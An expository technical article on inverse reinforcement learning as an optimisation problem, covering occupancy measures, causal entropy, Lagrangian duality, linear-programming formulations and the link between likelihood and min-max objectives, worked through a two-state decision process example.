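# Inverse reinforcement learning as an optimisation problem: dual formulations, occupancy matching and the cost of the inner loop

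## Background: decision processes, visit counts and Lagrange multipliers

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering an unknown reward function from observed behaviour that already earns a high reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total.

Inverse reinforcement learning suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims but would struggle to specify how much weight each one gets. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds examples from economics. A labour economist observes workers choosing between job offers and wants to infer the utility function behind their choices. A marketing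 analyst has customers' purchase histories and wants to predict how they will respond to a new offer. For the analyst, a reward can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour, because past purchases alone do not show how customers would respond to an offer nobody has made yet.

What goes in is a log: the states the expert was in, the actions the expert took and the states that followed. Rewards never appear in it. Most methods also need a model of how the environment responds to actions, or a simulator in which to try actions out. What comes out is a reward function, usually along with a policy that does well on it. (Many rewards fit the same log, so every method needs some way of choosing among them.)

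When the only goal is to imitate the expert, behavioural cloning is a simpler method. It uses supervised learning to fit the expert's choice in each state and needs no reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that cloning tends to need a lot of data because small errors carry the learner into states the expert seldom visited, where further errors compound. Learning a reward that ranks whole trajectories avoids this problem but takes more computation, since many inverse methods solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

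### A decision process with two states

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the process is in a state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the next state $s'$ follows with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, which depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A distribution $p_0$ fixes where the process starts. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is

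$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. One can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the process survives each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it lasts ten steps on average.

The expert is the person or system that the analyst observes, and its policy is $\pi_E$. The analyst assumes that $\pi_E$ does well, though perhaps not perfectly, on some reward that the analyst cannot see.

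A process with two states, A and B, is enough to check most of the theory by hand. In A the agent can "stay", which keeps it in A, or "go", which moves it to B. State B is absorbing, with a single action that leads back to B. The process starts in A, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is $\theta$ for each step in B and zero for each step in A. Whenever the expert is in A, it chooses "go" with probability 0.5. The analyst knows everything except $\theta$.

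### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times that the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

Its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in the example. Kang multiplies them by $1-\gamma$ to get a probability distribution. The formulas below leave this factor out, as Ho and Ermon do.

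The expert is still in A at step $t$ with probability $0.5^t$, so its discounted visits to A total $1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.45) = 1.818$. The remaining 8.182 of the ten discounted visits are to B. Since the expert chooses stay and go equally often in A, the pairs (A, stay) and (A, go) each have 0.909 visits. The analyst estimates these numbers by averaging discounted counts over recorded trajectories. With this discount, cutting the recordings off after 50 steps loses only about 0.05 of the ten visits.

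Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere, either from the start of the process or from the states that lead into it. This gives one linear equation for each state $s$, in which $(\bar s,\bar a)$ runs over all the state-action pairs that might lead into it:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) \;=\; \gamma\sum_{\bar s}\sum_{\bar a}\rho(\bar s,\bar a)\,P(s\mid \bar s,\bar a)\;+\;p_0(s), \qquad \rho \ge 0.$$

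These are the Bellman flow constraints. For state A in the example, the left side is 1.818. The right side is 1 for the start plus 0.9 times the 0.909 visits in which the expert stayed, which is also 1.818. For state B, the constraint requires the visits to B to equal nine times the visits to (A, go), which gives $9 \times 0.909 = 8.182$ (using the unrounded value of 0.909).

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the solutions of these equations as a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. In the example, the polytope is a line segment. One end is (0, 1, 9), the visits to (A, stay), (A, go) and B under the policy that always goes. The other end is (10, 0, 0), the visits under the policy that always stays. The visit counts of every other policy lie between them.

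Visit counts are convenient because expected return is linear in them:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The expert's return is $8.182\,\theta$. The return is harder to work with as a function of the policy, because an agent that goes with probability $p$ collects $\theta\,\big(10 - 1/(0.1+0.9p)\big)$, which is nonlinear in $p$. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, the return depends on the policy only through its feature expectations, which are the discounted expected sums of those features. The example has one feature, "being in B", and the expert's feature expectation is 8.182.

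Nothing is lost in moving from policies to visit counts. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that every $\rho$ satisfying the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy

$$\pi_\rho(a|s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

Their proof holds this policy fixed and multiplies the flow equation for each state by the action probabilities, which gives a square linear system with one equation for each state-action pair. Because $\gamma$ is below one, the system's matrix is invertible and the system has exactly one solution. The policy's true visit counts and $\rho$ both solve it, so they are equal. Ho and Ermon state the result as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and valid occupancy measures. This strictly holds only for the states that a policy reaches. In a state with zero visits, the ratio is undefined and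 the policy can be anything without changing the counts.

The correspondence lets us replace a random mixture of policies with a single policy that has the same visits. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once, at the start, and then either always goes or always stays. Its visits are the average of the two end points, (5, 0.5, 4.5). The ordinary policy that goes with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at every step in A has the same visits and hence the same return. Averaging the two policies action by action would instead give a probability of 1/2, which is the expert's policy and has quite different visits. Syed and colleagues use this conversion to turn the randomised mixtures from earlier algorithms into single policies. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) goes further and treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of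 a decision process.

### Causal entropy and soft-optimal behaviour

Suppose the expert maximised only expected return. The best policy would then always go when $\theta$ is positive and always stay when $\theta$ is negative. An expert who goes half the time would be optimal only if $\theta = 0$, which makes every policy optimal. Human demonstrators are inconsistent in this way, so a model that can't learn from inconsistent behaviour is of little use.

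The usual repair is to model the expert as maximising expected return plus a bonus for randomness. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the bonus lets the analyst treat poor actions as random mistakes, and no demonstration has probability zero under the model. The bonus is the causal entropy,

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]=-\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\pi(a|s),$$

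with natural logarithms. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the principle for settings in which information arrives step by step. The word "causal" refers to the conditioning: the formula measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. Entropy over whole trajectories would also include the randomness of the environment's own transitions. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising this larger quantity favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, simply because they are uncertain. In the two-state example the transitions are deterministic and the problem does not arise. The expert tosses a fair coin on each of its 1.818 visits to A and has no choice in B, so its causal entropy is $1.818 \times \log 2 = 1.260$.

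The policy that maximises return plus causal entropy is the soft-optimal policy. Two equations determine it:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting soft-optimally from then on, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. Together they make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form with a plain maximum over actions where this one has the log-sum-exp, which exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The policy itself is a softmax,

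$$\pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},$$

so better actions are exponentially more likely and every action keeps some probability.

Kang proves that the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, as an operation on $Q$, is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. Applying it repeatedly, which is called soft value iteration, therefore converges to a unique solution from any starting guess. Gleave and Toyer derive their version for tasks of fixed length with policies that may change over time. *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (Bloem and Bambos, 2014) extended the framework to the infinite-horizon discounted setting that the example uses.

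Economists derived the same softmax from dynamic discrete choice models, in which people always take the best option, but each option's payoff includes a private random shock that the analyst does not see. Kang shows that the two models give identical behaviour if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, suitably centred and scaled. An analyst who sees only states and actions therefore cannot distinguish a person who randomises from one who responds to private shocks.

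In the example the soft Bellman equation nearly solves itself. State B has one action, so $V(B)=\theta+0.9\,V(B)$, which gives $V(B)=10\theta$. Going is worth $0.9\times 10\theta = 9\theta$ and staying is worth $0.9\,V(A)$, so

$$V(A)=\log\big(e^{9\theta}+e^{0.9V(A)}\big).$$

With $\theta=0$ the solution is $V(A)=1.802$, and the probability of going is $e^{-1.802}=0.165$. The agent prefers to stay even with no reward at stake because it values randomness and B offers no choices. With $\theta=1$ the solution is $V(A)=9.490$, and the probability of going rises to 0.613. The inverse problem is to find the $\theta$ at which this probability is 0.5. Since the probability increases with $\theta$, the answer lies between 0 and 1.

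| Policy in A | Chance of "go" | Visits to (A, stay) | Visits to (A, go) | Visits to B | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same visits as the coin toss at the start | 0.091 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.675 |
| Soft-optimal for $\theta=0$ | 0.165 | 3.361 | 0.664 | 5.975 | 1.802 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 8.182 | 1.260 |
| Always go | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

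The entropy in the last column rises to a single peak and then falls. This reflects a general result, proved by Ho and Ermon, that causal entropy is a strictly concave function of the visit counts. Adding a linear term, such as the expected return, keeps the function strictly concave, so for each reward exactly one set of visit counts maximises the sum.

### Lagrange multipliers and the dual problem

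Reward recovery becomes an optimisation problem with the constraint that the learner's visits match the expert's. Lagrange multipliers are the standard tool for such problems. A simple example is to minimise $x_1^2+x_2^2$ subject to $x_1+x_2=1$. By symmetry, the minimum is at $x_1=x_2=\tfrac12$, with value $\tfrac12$.

The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price. It adds to the objective a multiple $\nu$, the Lagrange multiplier, of the amount by which the constraint fails:

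$$L(x,\nu)=x_1^2+x_2^2+\nu\,(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The variables $x$ are now free. For a given $\nu$, setting the derivatives to zero gives $x_1=x_2=-\nu/2$, and putting this back into $L$ gives the dual function

$$g(\nu)=\min_x L(x,\nu)=-\tfrac12\nu^2-\nu.$$

Every value of $g$ is a lower bound on the original optimum. At any $x$ that satisfies the constraint, the added term is zero and $L$ equals the objective, so the minimum of $L$ over all $x$ cannot exceed the objective at any such point. The dual problem is to find the largest of these bounds. Here $g$ is largest at $\nu=-1$, where it equals $\tfrac12$, the same as the original optimum. The $x$ that minimises $L$ at $\nu=-1$ is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so knowing the right $\nu$ is enough to recover the solution by minimising $L$ without constraints.

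Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* shows that the lower bound, known as weak duality, holds for every problem. Strong duality, where the two optimal values are equal, usually holds for convex problems, and Slater's condition guarantees it. The condition requires some point in the interior of the problem's domain to satisfy the equality constraints and strictly satisfy the inequality constraints, though linear inequalities may hold with equality. It also guarantees that some finite multiplier attains the best bound.

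Using visit counts as the variables makes the matching problem convex. Gleave and Toyer pose the problem over policies and note that this form "is not convex in general". Ho and Ermon pose it over occupancy measures, where the flow constraints are linear and the negative of the causal entropy is convex, so strong duality holds. A finite optimal multiplier may still not exist. If the expert in the example always went, the learner would have to go with probability 1 to match it, and a softmax reaches that only as $\theta$ grows without limit.

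Two further properties of multipliers matter for algorithms. First, the slope of the dual function equals the amount by which the current inner solution violates the constraint. In the small problem, the slope of $g$ is $-\nu-1$, which equals $x_1+x_2-1$ when $x_1=x_2=-\nu/2$. At $\nu=0$ the inner solution is $(0,0)$ and the sum falls short by 1, so the slope is $-1$ and $\nu$ should decrease. An algorithm can thus improve its multipliers without differentiating through the inner minimisation. Second, the size of the best multiplier measures how quickly the optimal value changes as the constraint shifts. If the required sum is $1+v$ instead of 1, the optimal value is $(1+v)^2/2$, which grows at rate 1 at $v=0$, the negative of the best $\nu$.

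The softmax policy can also be derived with a Lagrange multiplier. In a single state, the agent chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q_a - \sum_a q_a\log q_a$ subject to $\sum_a q_a=1$. With a multiplier $\eta$ on the constraint, the first-order condition is $Q_a-\log q_a-1-\eta=0$, so $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q_a}$. Since the probabilities sum to one, $\eta+1=\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$. The right-hand side is the soft value $V$, so $V$ equals the multiplier plus one.

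Duals often come out more quickly with the help of the convex conjugate. The conjugate of a function $f$ is

$$f^*(y)=\sup_x\,\big(x\cdot y-f(x)\big),$$

the largest amount by which the linear function with slope $y$ exceeds $f$. For $f(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2$ the conjugate is $(y_1^2+y_2^2)/4$. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a general formula for problems with linear constraints, which in the small problem reads $g(\nu)=-f^*(-\nu,-\nu)-\nu$ and yields $-\tfrac12\nu^2-\nu$ at once. The calculation in the previous paragraph was also a conjugate: log-sum-exp is the conjugate of negative entropy on the set of probability distributions.

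Some conjugates convert limits on one quantity into penalties on another. The course notes *Dual Conjugacy* show that if a function is zero on a set $C$ and infinite outside it, its conjugate is the support function of $C$, the largest value of $x\cdot y$ over all $x$ in $C$. If $C$ is the interval from $-1$ to 1, the support function is $|y|$. If $C$ is the whole line, it is zero at $y=0$ and infinite everywhere else, which amounts to requiring $y=0$. Ho and Ermon take the conjugate of a regulariser on the cost function and evaluate it at the gap between the learner's and the expert's visits, so the limits an analyst puts on the cost determine how strictly the visits must match.

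### Costs, rewards and the direction of the dual

Authors disagree about signs, and the disagreement causes more confusion than it should. Some write a cost $c$ for the expert to minimise, others a reward $r=-c$ for the expert to maximise. Ho and Ermon use costs. Without a regulariser, their problem is

$$\max_c\;\Big\{\min_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-H(\pi)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]\Big\},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ is short for the discounted expected sum of costs. Putting $c=-r$ reverses the sign of everything inside the braces, and the same problem becomes

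$$\min_r\;\Big\{\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]\Big\}.$$

One maximises the dual when the multipliers are costs and minimises it when they are rewards. The best reward is the negative of the best cost, and the learner's policy is the same either way. Gleave and Toyer use rewards and minimise the dual, but keep the traditional name "dual ascent". "Dual descent" is more accurate when the multipliers are rewards, as they are in the formulas from here on.

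Switching to rewards also changes the dual function's values from lower bounds to upper bounds on the optimum, because the original problem is now to maximise causal entropy subject to matching the expert. In the example, the constraint is that the learner make 8.182 visits to B. Only the expert's own policy satisfies it, so the constrained optimum is that policy's causal entropy, 1.260. The dual function is $V(A)-8.182\,\theta$, which equals 1.802 at $\theta=0$ and 1.308 at $\theta=1$, both above 1.260.

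## Choosing the objective: four ways to pose reward recovery

The dual problem above is one of four common ways to pose reward recovery. Inverse optimality finds rewards under which the expert is optimal. Worst-case methods find a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward in some class. The entropy-regularised min-max problem finds the reward that minimises the gap between the best achievable return plus entropy and the expert's return. Maximum likelihood selects the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable.

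### Rewards under which the expert is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward $R$ depends only on the state and the expert takes action $a_1$ everywhere. Write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The expert's value in each state is then $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the expert picks, so $a_1$ is optimal exactly when it leads to next states that are at least as good on average, $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$ for every $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

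$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0 .$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$, so a linear program can search over all the rewards that satisfy them.

In the two-state process with an expert who always goes, the values are $V(B)=10R_B$ and $V(A)=R_A+9R_B$. Going leads to B and staying leads to A, so the expert is optimal when $10R_B\ge R_A+9R_B$, or $R_B\ge R_A$. Half of all possible rewards satisfy this condition, including every constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. One of these is $R=0$, and a solver that looks for any feasible point may well return it.

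Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose among the feasible rewards with an objective. It adds up, over states, the margin by which $a_1$ beats the next best action, then subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards. An upper limit on the size of each reward keeps the solution finite. If the rewards in the example must lie between $-1$ and 1, the objective is

$$R_B-R_A-\lambda\big(|R_A|+|R_B|\big).$$

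The solution is $R_A=-1$, $R_B=1$ when $\lambda$ is below 1, and both rewards are zero when $\lambda$ is above 1. The blog notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe this jump as a phase transition and suggest setting $\lambda$ just below it. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a support vector machine, which fixes the margin and minimises the sum of absolute rewards. With a margin of 1, the rewards in the example must satisfy $R_B-R_A\ge 1$. This rules out constant rewards but leaves a tie between $(R_A, R_B)=(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and every point between them.

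Margins help only if the expert has a clear favourite action. The expert in the running example goes half the time, so both actions would have to be optimal, which forces $R_A=R_B$. The reward must then be constant, so no positive margin is possible.

### Certifying near-optimality with a value vector

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement of exact optimality. For each demonstrator, the analyst declares an upper bound $\epsilon$ on how far that demonstrator's return falls below the optimum. The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with all the bounds.

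Checking whether a reward belongs to the set seems to require the best possible return under it, and hence a reinforcement learning problem. Linear programming duality avoids this. Let $v$ be a vector with one number per state, and define $(M^\top v)(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$. A reward $r$ is feasible if some $v$ satisfies

$$M^\top v\;\ge\; r,\qquad p_0^\top v-r^\top\rho_{\pi_E}\;\le\;\epsilon .$$

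To see why, multiply the first inequality by the visit counts of any policy and add up over state-action pairs. By the flow constraints the left side becomes $p_0^\top v$, and the right side is that policy's return. So no policy can earn more than $p_0^\top v$, and the second inequality puts the expert within $\epsilon$ of this ceiling. The vector $v$ is a certificate of near-optimality. Since $r$ and $v$ both enter linearly, one linear program can search for them together, with no inner loop. (Kim and colleagues normalise visits to sum to one, so their $\epsilon$ is $1-\gamma$ times this one.)

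With $\theta=1$ in the example, the certificate $v(A)=9$, $v(B)=10$ satisfies all three inequalities. The ceiling is 9 and the expert earns 8.182, so this reward is feasible for any tolerance of at least 0.818. For negative $\theta$, the best policy stays in A and earns nothing, while the expert loses $8.182\,|\theta|$. A tolerance of 0.818 therefore admits every $\theta$ from $-0.1$ to 1. This set still includes zero, but the data now bound the reward in both directions.

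The program has $|S||A|+|S|$ variables, one for each reward and one for each state value. It has $|S||A|$ Bellman inequalities, $M^\top v\ge r$, and one more inequality for each demonstrator, plus any limits on the rewards. A 20 by 20 grid with five actions gives 2,400 variables and 2,000 Bellman inequalities, which a modern solver can handle easily.

To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but not the constant reward, so they also choose the feasible reward that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and a clearly worse baseline policy. When no natural baseline exists, they suggest a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. In the two-state example, the expert also acts this way, so the gap would be zero for every reward. With "always stay" as the baseline and a tolerance of 0.818, the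 program puts all the reward on B.

Each additional demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink. Kim and colleagues tested this on the grid just described, with 20 shortcut portals added. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise walked. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, on a scale that cannot exceed 1. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy baseline fitted to the pooled data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because pooling makes frequent actions look rewarding and the most frequent action at any portal was to walk past it.

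The weak point is the choice of $\epsilon$, because an analyst who does not know the true reward will seldom know how far a demonstrator is from optimal under it. If the bound is too tight, the program excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues recommend treating unknown bounds as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while watching validation performance.

#### Continuous states and actions

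For a robot arm or a car, $v$ becomes a function over a continuum of states, and there is one inequality for every state and action. The linear program then has infinitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, cut it down to a finite size in two steps. They work with a cost $c$ and a value function $u$, and their central quantity is the slack,

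$$c(s,a)-u(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')\mid s,a].$$

The slack may not fall below $-\epsilon$ anywhere, and its total along the expert's path may not exceed $\epsilon$. The program minimises $\epsilon$.

The first step is to write $c$ and $u$ as weighted sums of chosen basis functions, with a limit on the weights, which leaves finitely many unknowns. The second is to enforce the inequalities only at randomly sampled states and actions. Results from randomised convex optimisation then bound the probability that the solution badly violates the unsampled constraints. If all the constraints hold, the expert is within $\epsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal for the recovered cost, which is $11\epsilon$ when $\gamma=0.9$. A poor choice of basis functions increases the smallest achievable $\epsilon$.

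Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude constant costs by requiring the slack to integrate to one over all states and actions. In the two-state process, this rule again creates a problem for inverse optimality when the expert is random. With $\epsilon=0$, the slack must be zero at every state-action pair the expert visits. The coin-tossing expert visits all three, so the slack can't add up to one and the program has no exact solution.

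### Doing as well as the expert under every reward in a class

Abbeel and Ng set aside the question of which reward is the true one. They assumed a reward of the form $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $w$ from some set $W$, and looked for a policy that would do nearly as well as the expert whatever the weights. With $\mu(\pi)$ for the feature expectations of a policy, the problem is

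$$\max_\pi\;\min_{w\in W}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\big).$$

If $W$ contains all weight vectors of length at most 1, the worst case is minus the distance between the two feature expectations. The best policy is then the one that comes closest to matching the expert's features. (A different $W$ gives a different measure of distance, by way of the conjugates introduced earlier.)

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, restricted the weights to a smaller set, in which they are non-negative and sum to one. This suits an analyst who knows that every feature is desirable but not how much each one matters. The worst case is then the single feature on which the learner does worst relative to the expert. Syed and Schapire treated the problem as a repeated game between a policy and a weight vector, and showed that the resulting policy may be substantially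 better than the expert's.

The example has one feature, time in B. If its weight could be anywhere from $-1$ to 1, the learner would have to match the expert's 8.182 visits, because any difference could count against it. If the weight is 1, the learner should always go, which beats the expert by 0.818. Adding "time in A" as a second desirable feature removes this advantage, because visits to the two states always add up to ten and any gain on one feature is a loss on the other.

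The game can also be a single linear program, as Syed and colleagues showed in 2008. Its variables are the visit counts and one number $B$, the margin over the expert on the worst feature:

$$\max_{\rho\ge0,\;B}\; B\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a)-\mu_i(\pi_E)\ge B\;\text{ for each feature } i,$$

together with the Bellman flow constraints. With $k$ features there are $|S||A|+1$ variables, $|S|$ equations and $k$ inequalities, besides the requirement that visits be non-negative. An off-the-shelf solver does the rest. In their experiments Syed and colleagues found this up to two orders of magnitude faster than the existing iterative methods, which solve a decision process in every round.

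The program returns a policy. As a way of recovering rewards, the worst-case formulation has the same difficulty as inverse optimality. Swapping the order of the two players in the example means choosing the $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 that minimises the gap between the best possible return and the expert's. The gap is $0.818\,\theta$ for positive $\theta$ and $8.182\,|\theta|$ for negative $\theta$, so the minimum is at $\theta=0$. The game produces a policy that matches the expert perfectly, but the reward it recovers is uninformative.

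### Adding causal entropy

The remedy is the bonus for randomness. Adding it gives the entropy-regularised min-max problem, which is the dual problem from the previous section with the reward restricted to a class $\mathcal R$:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]\Big\}.$$

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning both build on it.

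In the example, the quantity in braces is the earlier dual function, $V(A)-8.182\,\theta$. At the minimum, the soft-optimal policy visits B as often as the expert does, so it goes from A to B half the time. Going and staying then have equal value, $9\theta=0.9\,V(A)$, and the soft Bellman equation becomes $V(A)=\log 2+0.9\,V(A)$. Hence $V(A)=10\log 2$ and $\theta=\log 2=0.693$. The expert's behaviour, which pointed to a zero reward without entropy, now indicates a preference for B, because an agent with no preference would go with probability only 0.165. Doubling the weight on entropy would double $\theta$.

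The maximum over policies is convex in the reward because, for any fixed policy, the expression in braces is affine in the reward, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. This holds for any dynamics and any amount of data. Convexity carries over to the weights when the reward is linear in features, but not to the parameters of a neural network.

When no reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly, minimising the loss still finds the closest available imitation, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's trajectories to those of the soft-optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for tasks of fixed length without discounting, the loss exceeds the expert's causal entropy by exactly this divergence. The divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to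 what the expert does. If entropy has a weight other than 1, the divergence is multiplied by that weight. The discounted example behaves in the same way. At $\theta=1$ the loss is 1.308, which is 0.048 above the expert's entropy of 1.260. The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands on "go" with probability 0.613 is 0.026, and multiplying it by the expert's 1.818 tosses also gives 0.048.

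All this costs an inner loop. Each evaluation of the objective requires the best policy for the current reward.

### Making the expert's actions probable

A statistician would probably start from the likelihood. The soft-optimal policy assigns a probability to every action, so an analyst can choose the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write this as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another:

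$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta]+H(\pi)\big).$$

The upper level adjusts the reward to fit the data, and the lower level finds the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Solving the lower level fully for each reward brings back the inner loop, but Zeng and colleagues' algorithm takes only one policy step per reward step.

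In the example, the expert makes 0.909 visits to each action in A, and B has only one action. The negative log-likelihood is therefore $-0.909\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(\text{stay})+\log\pi_\theta(\text{go})\big)$, which equals 1.802 at $\theta=0$ and 1.308 at $\theta=1$. The min-max objective has exactly the same values at these points, so the two objectives must be closely related.

### When likelihood and min-max agree

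Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain the agreement with a return decomposition, an identity that holds separately for every trajectory. The discounted version follows from the softmax formula for the policy, which gives

$$-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=V(s_t)-r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t].$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up over the trajectory. If the last term contained the value of the state that actually came next, instead of the average over possible next states, successive values would cancel and only $V(s_0)$ would remain. Putting the difference back as a correction gives, for a process with a fixed start,

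$$-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=\underbrace{V(s_0)-\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

The last sum measures how much better the environment's transitions turned out than the expert could have expected. Its average under the true dynamics is zero, whatever policy the expert follows, so with unlimited data the negative log-likelihood and the min-max loss are the same function of the reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, as in the two-state process, the sum is always zero and the two agree on every finite data set. A random starting state adds another term of this kind, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the negative log-likelihood remains convex if the start is the only source of randomness.

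The luck vanishes under any dynamics if the reward is $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$ for some policy $\pi$. Because the action probabilities sum to one, the soft value is then zero in every state, and the soft-optimal policy is $\pi$ itself. In the example, this reward is $-0.693$ for either action in A and zero in B, and it produces the same coin-tossing behaviour as $\theta=0.693$. Solving the min-max problem over all rewards of this kind amounts to behavioural cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore differs from cloning only if the analyst restricts the reward class, for example to a few features. Knowledge of the dynamics affects the answer only through this restriction.

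With random transitions and a finite log, the luck does not average out and the two objectives separate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small counterexample with two steps, two states $x$ and $y$, and two actions $a$ and $b$. The process starts in $x$. Action $a$ leads to $y$ for certain, while $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. Only the second step pays anything: action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in $x$ and $\theta_y$ in $y$, and $b$ earns nothing. The log contains a single trajectory, in which the expert chose $b$, landed in $y$ and chose $a$. They report the negative log-likelihood at two rewards and at the midpoint between them. The return decomposition splits each value into its two parts:

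| Reward $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so it is not convex. The min-max loss is lower at the midpoint, which is consistent with convexity. The negative log-likelihood fails to be convex because of the luck term, which is a difference between soft values. Each soft value is convex in the reward, but a difference of convex functions need not be convex.

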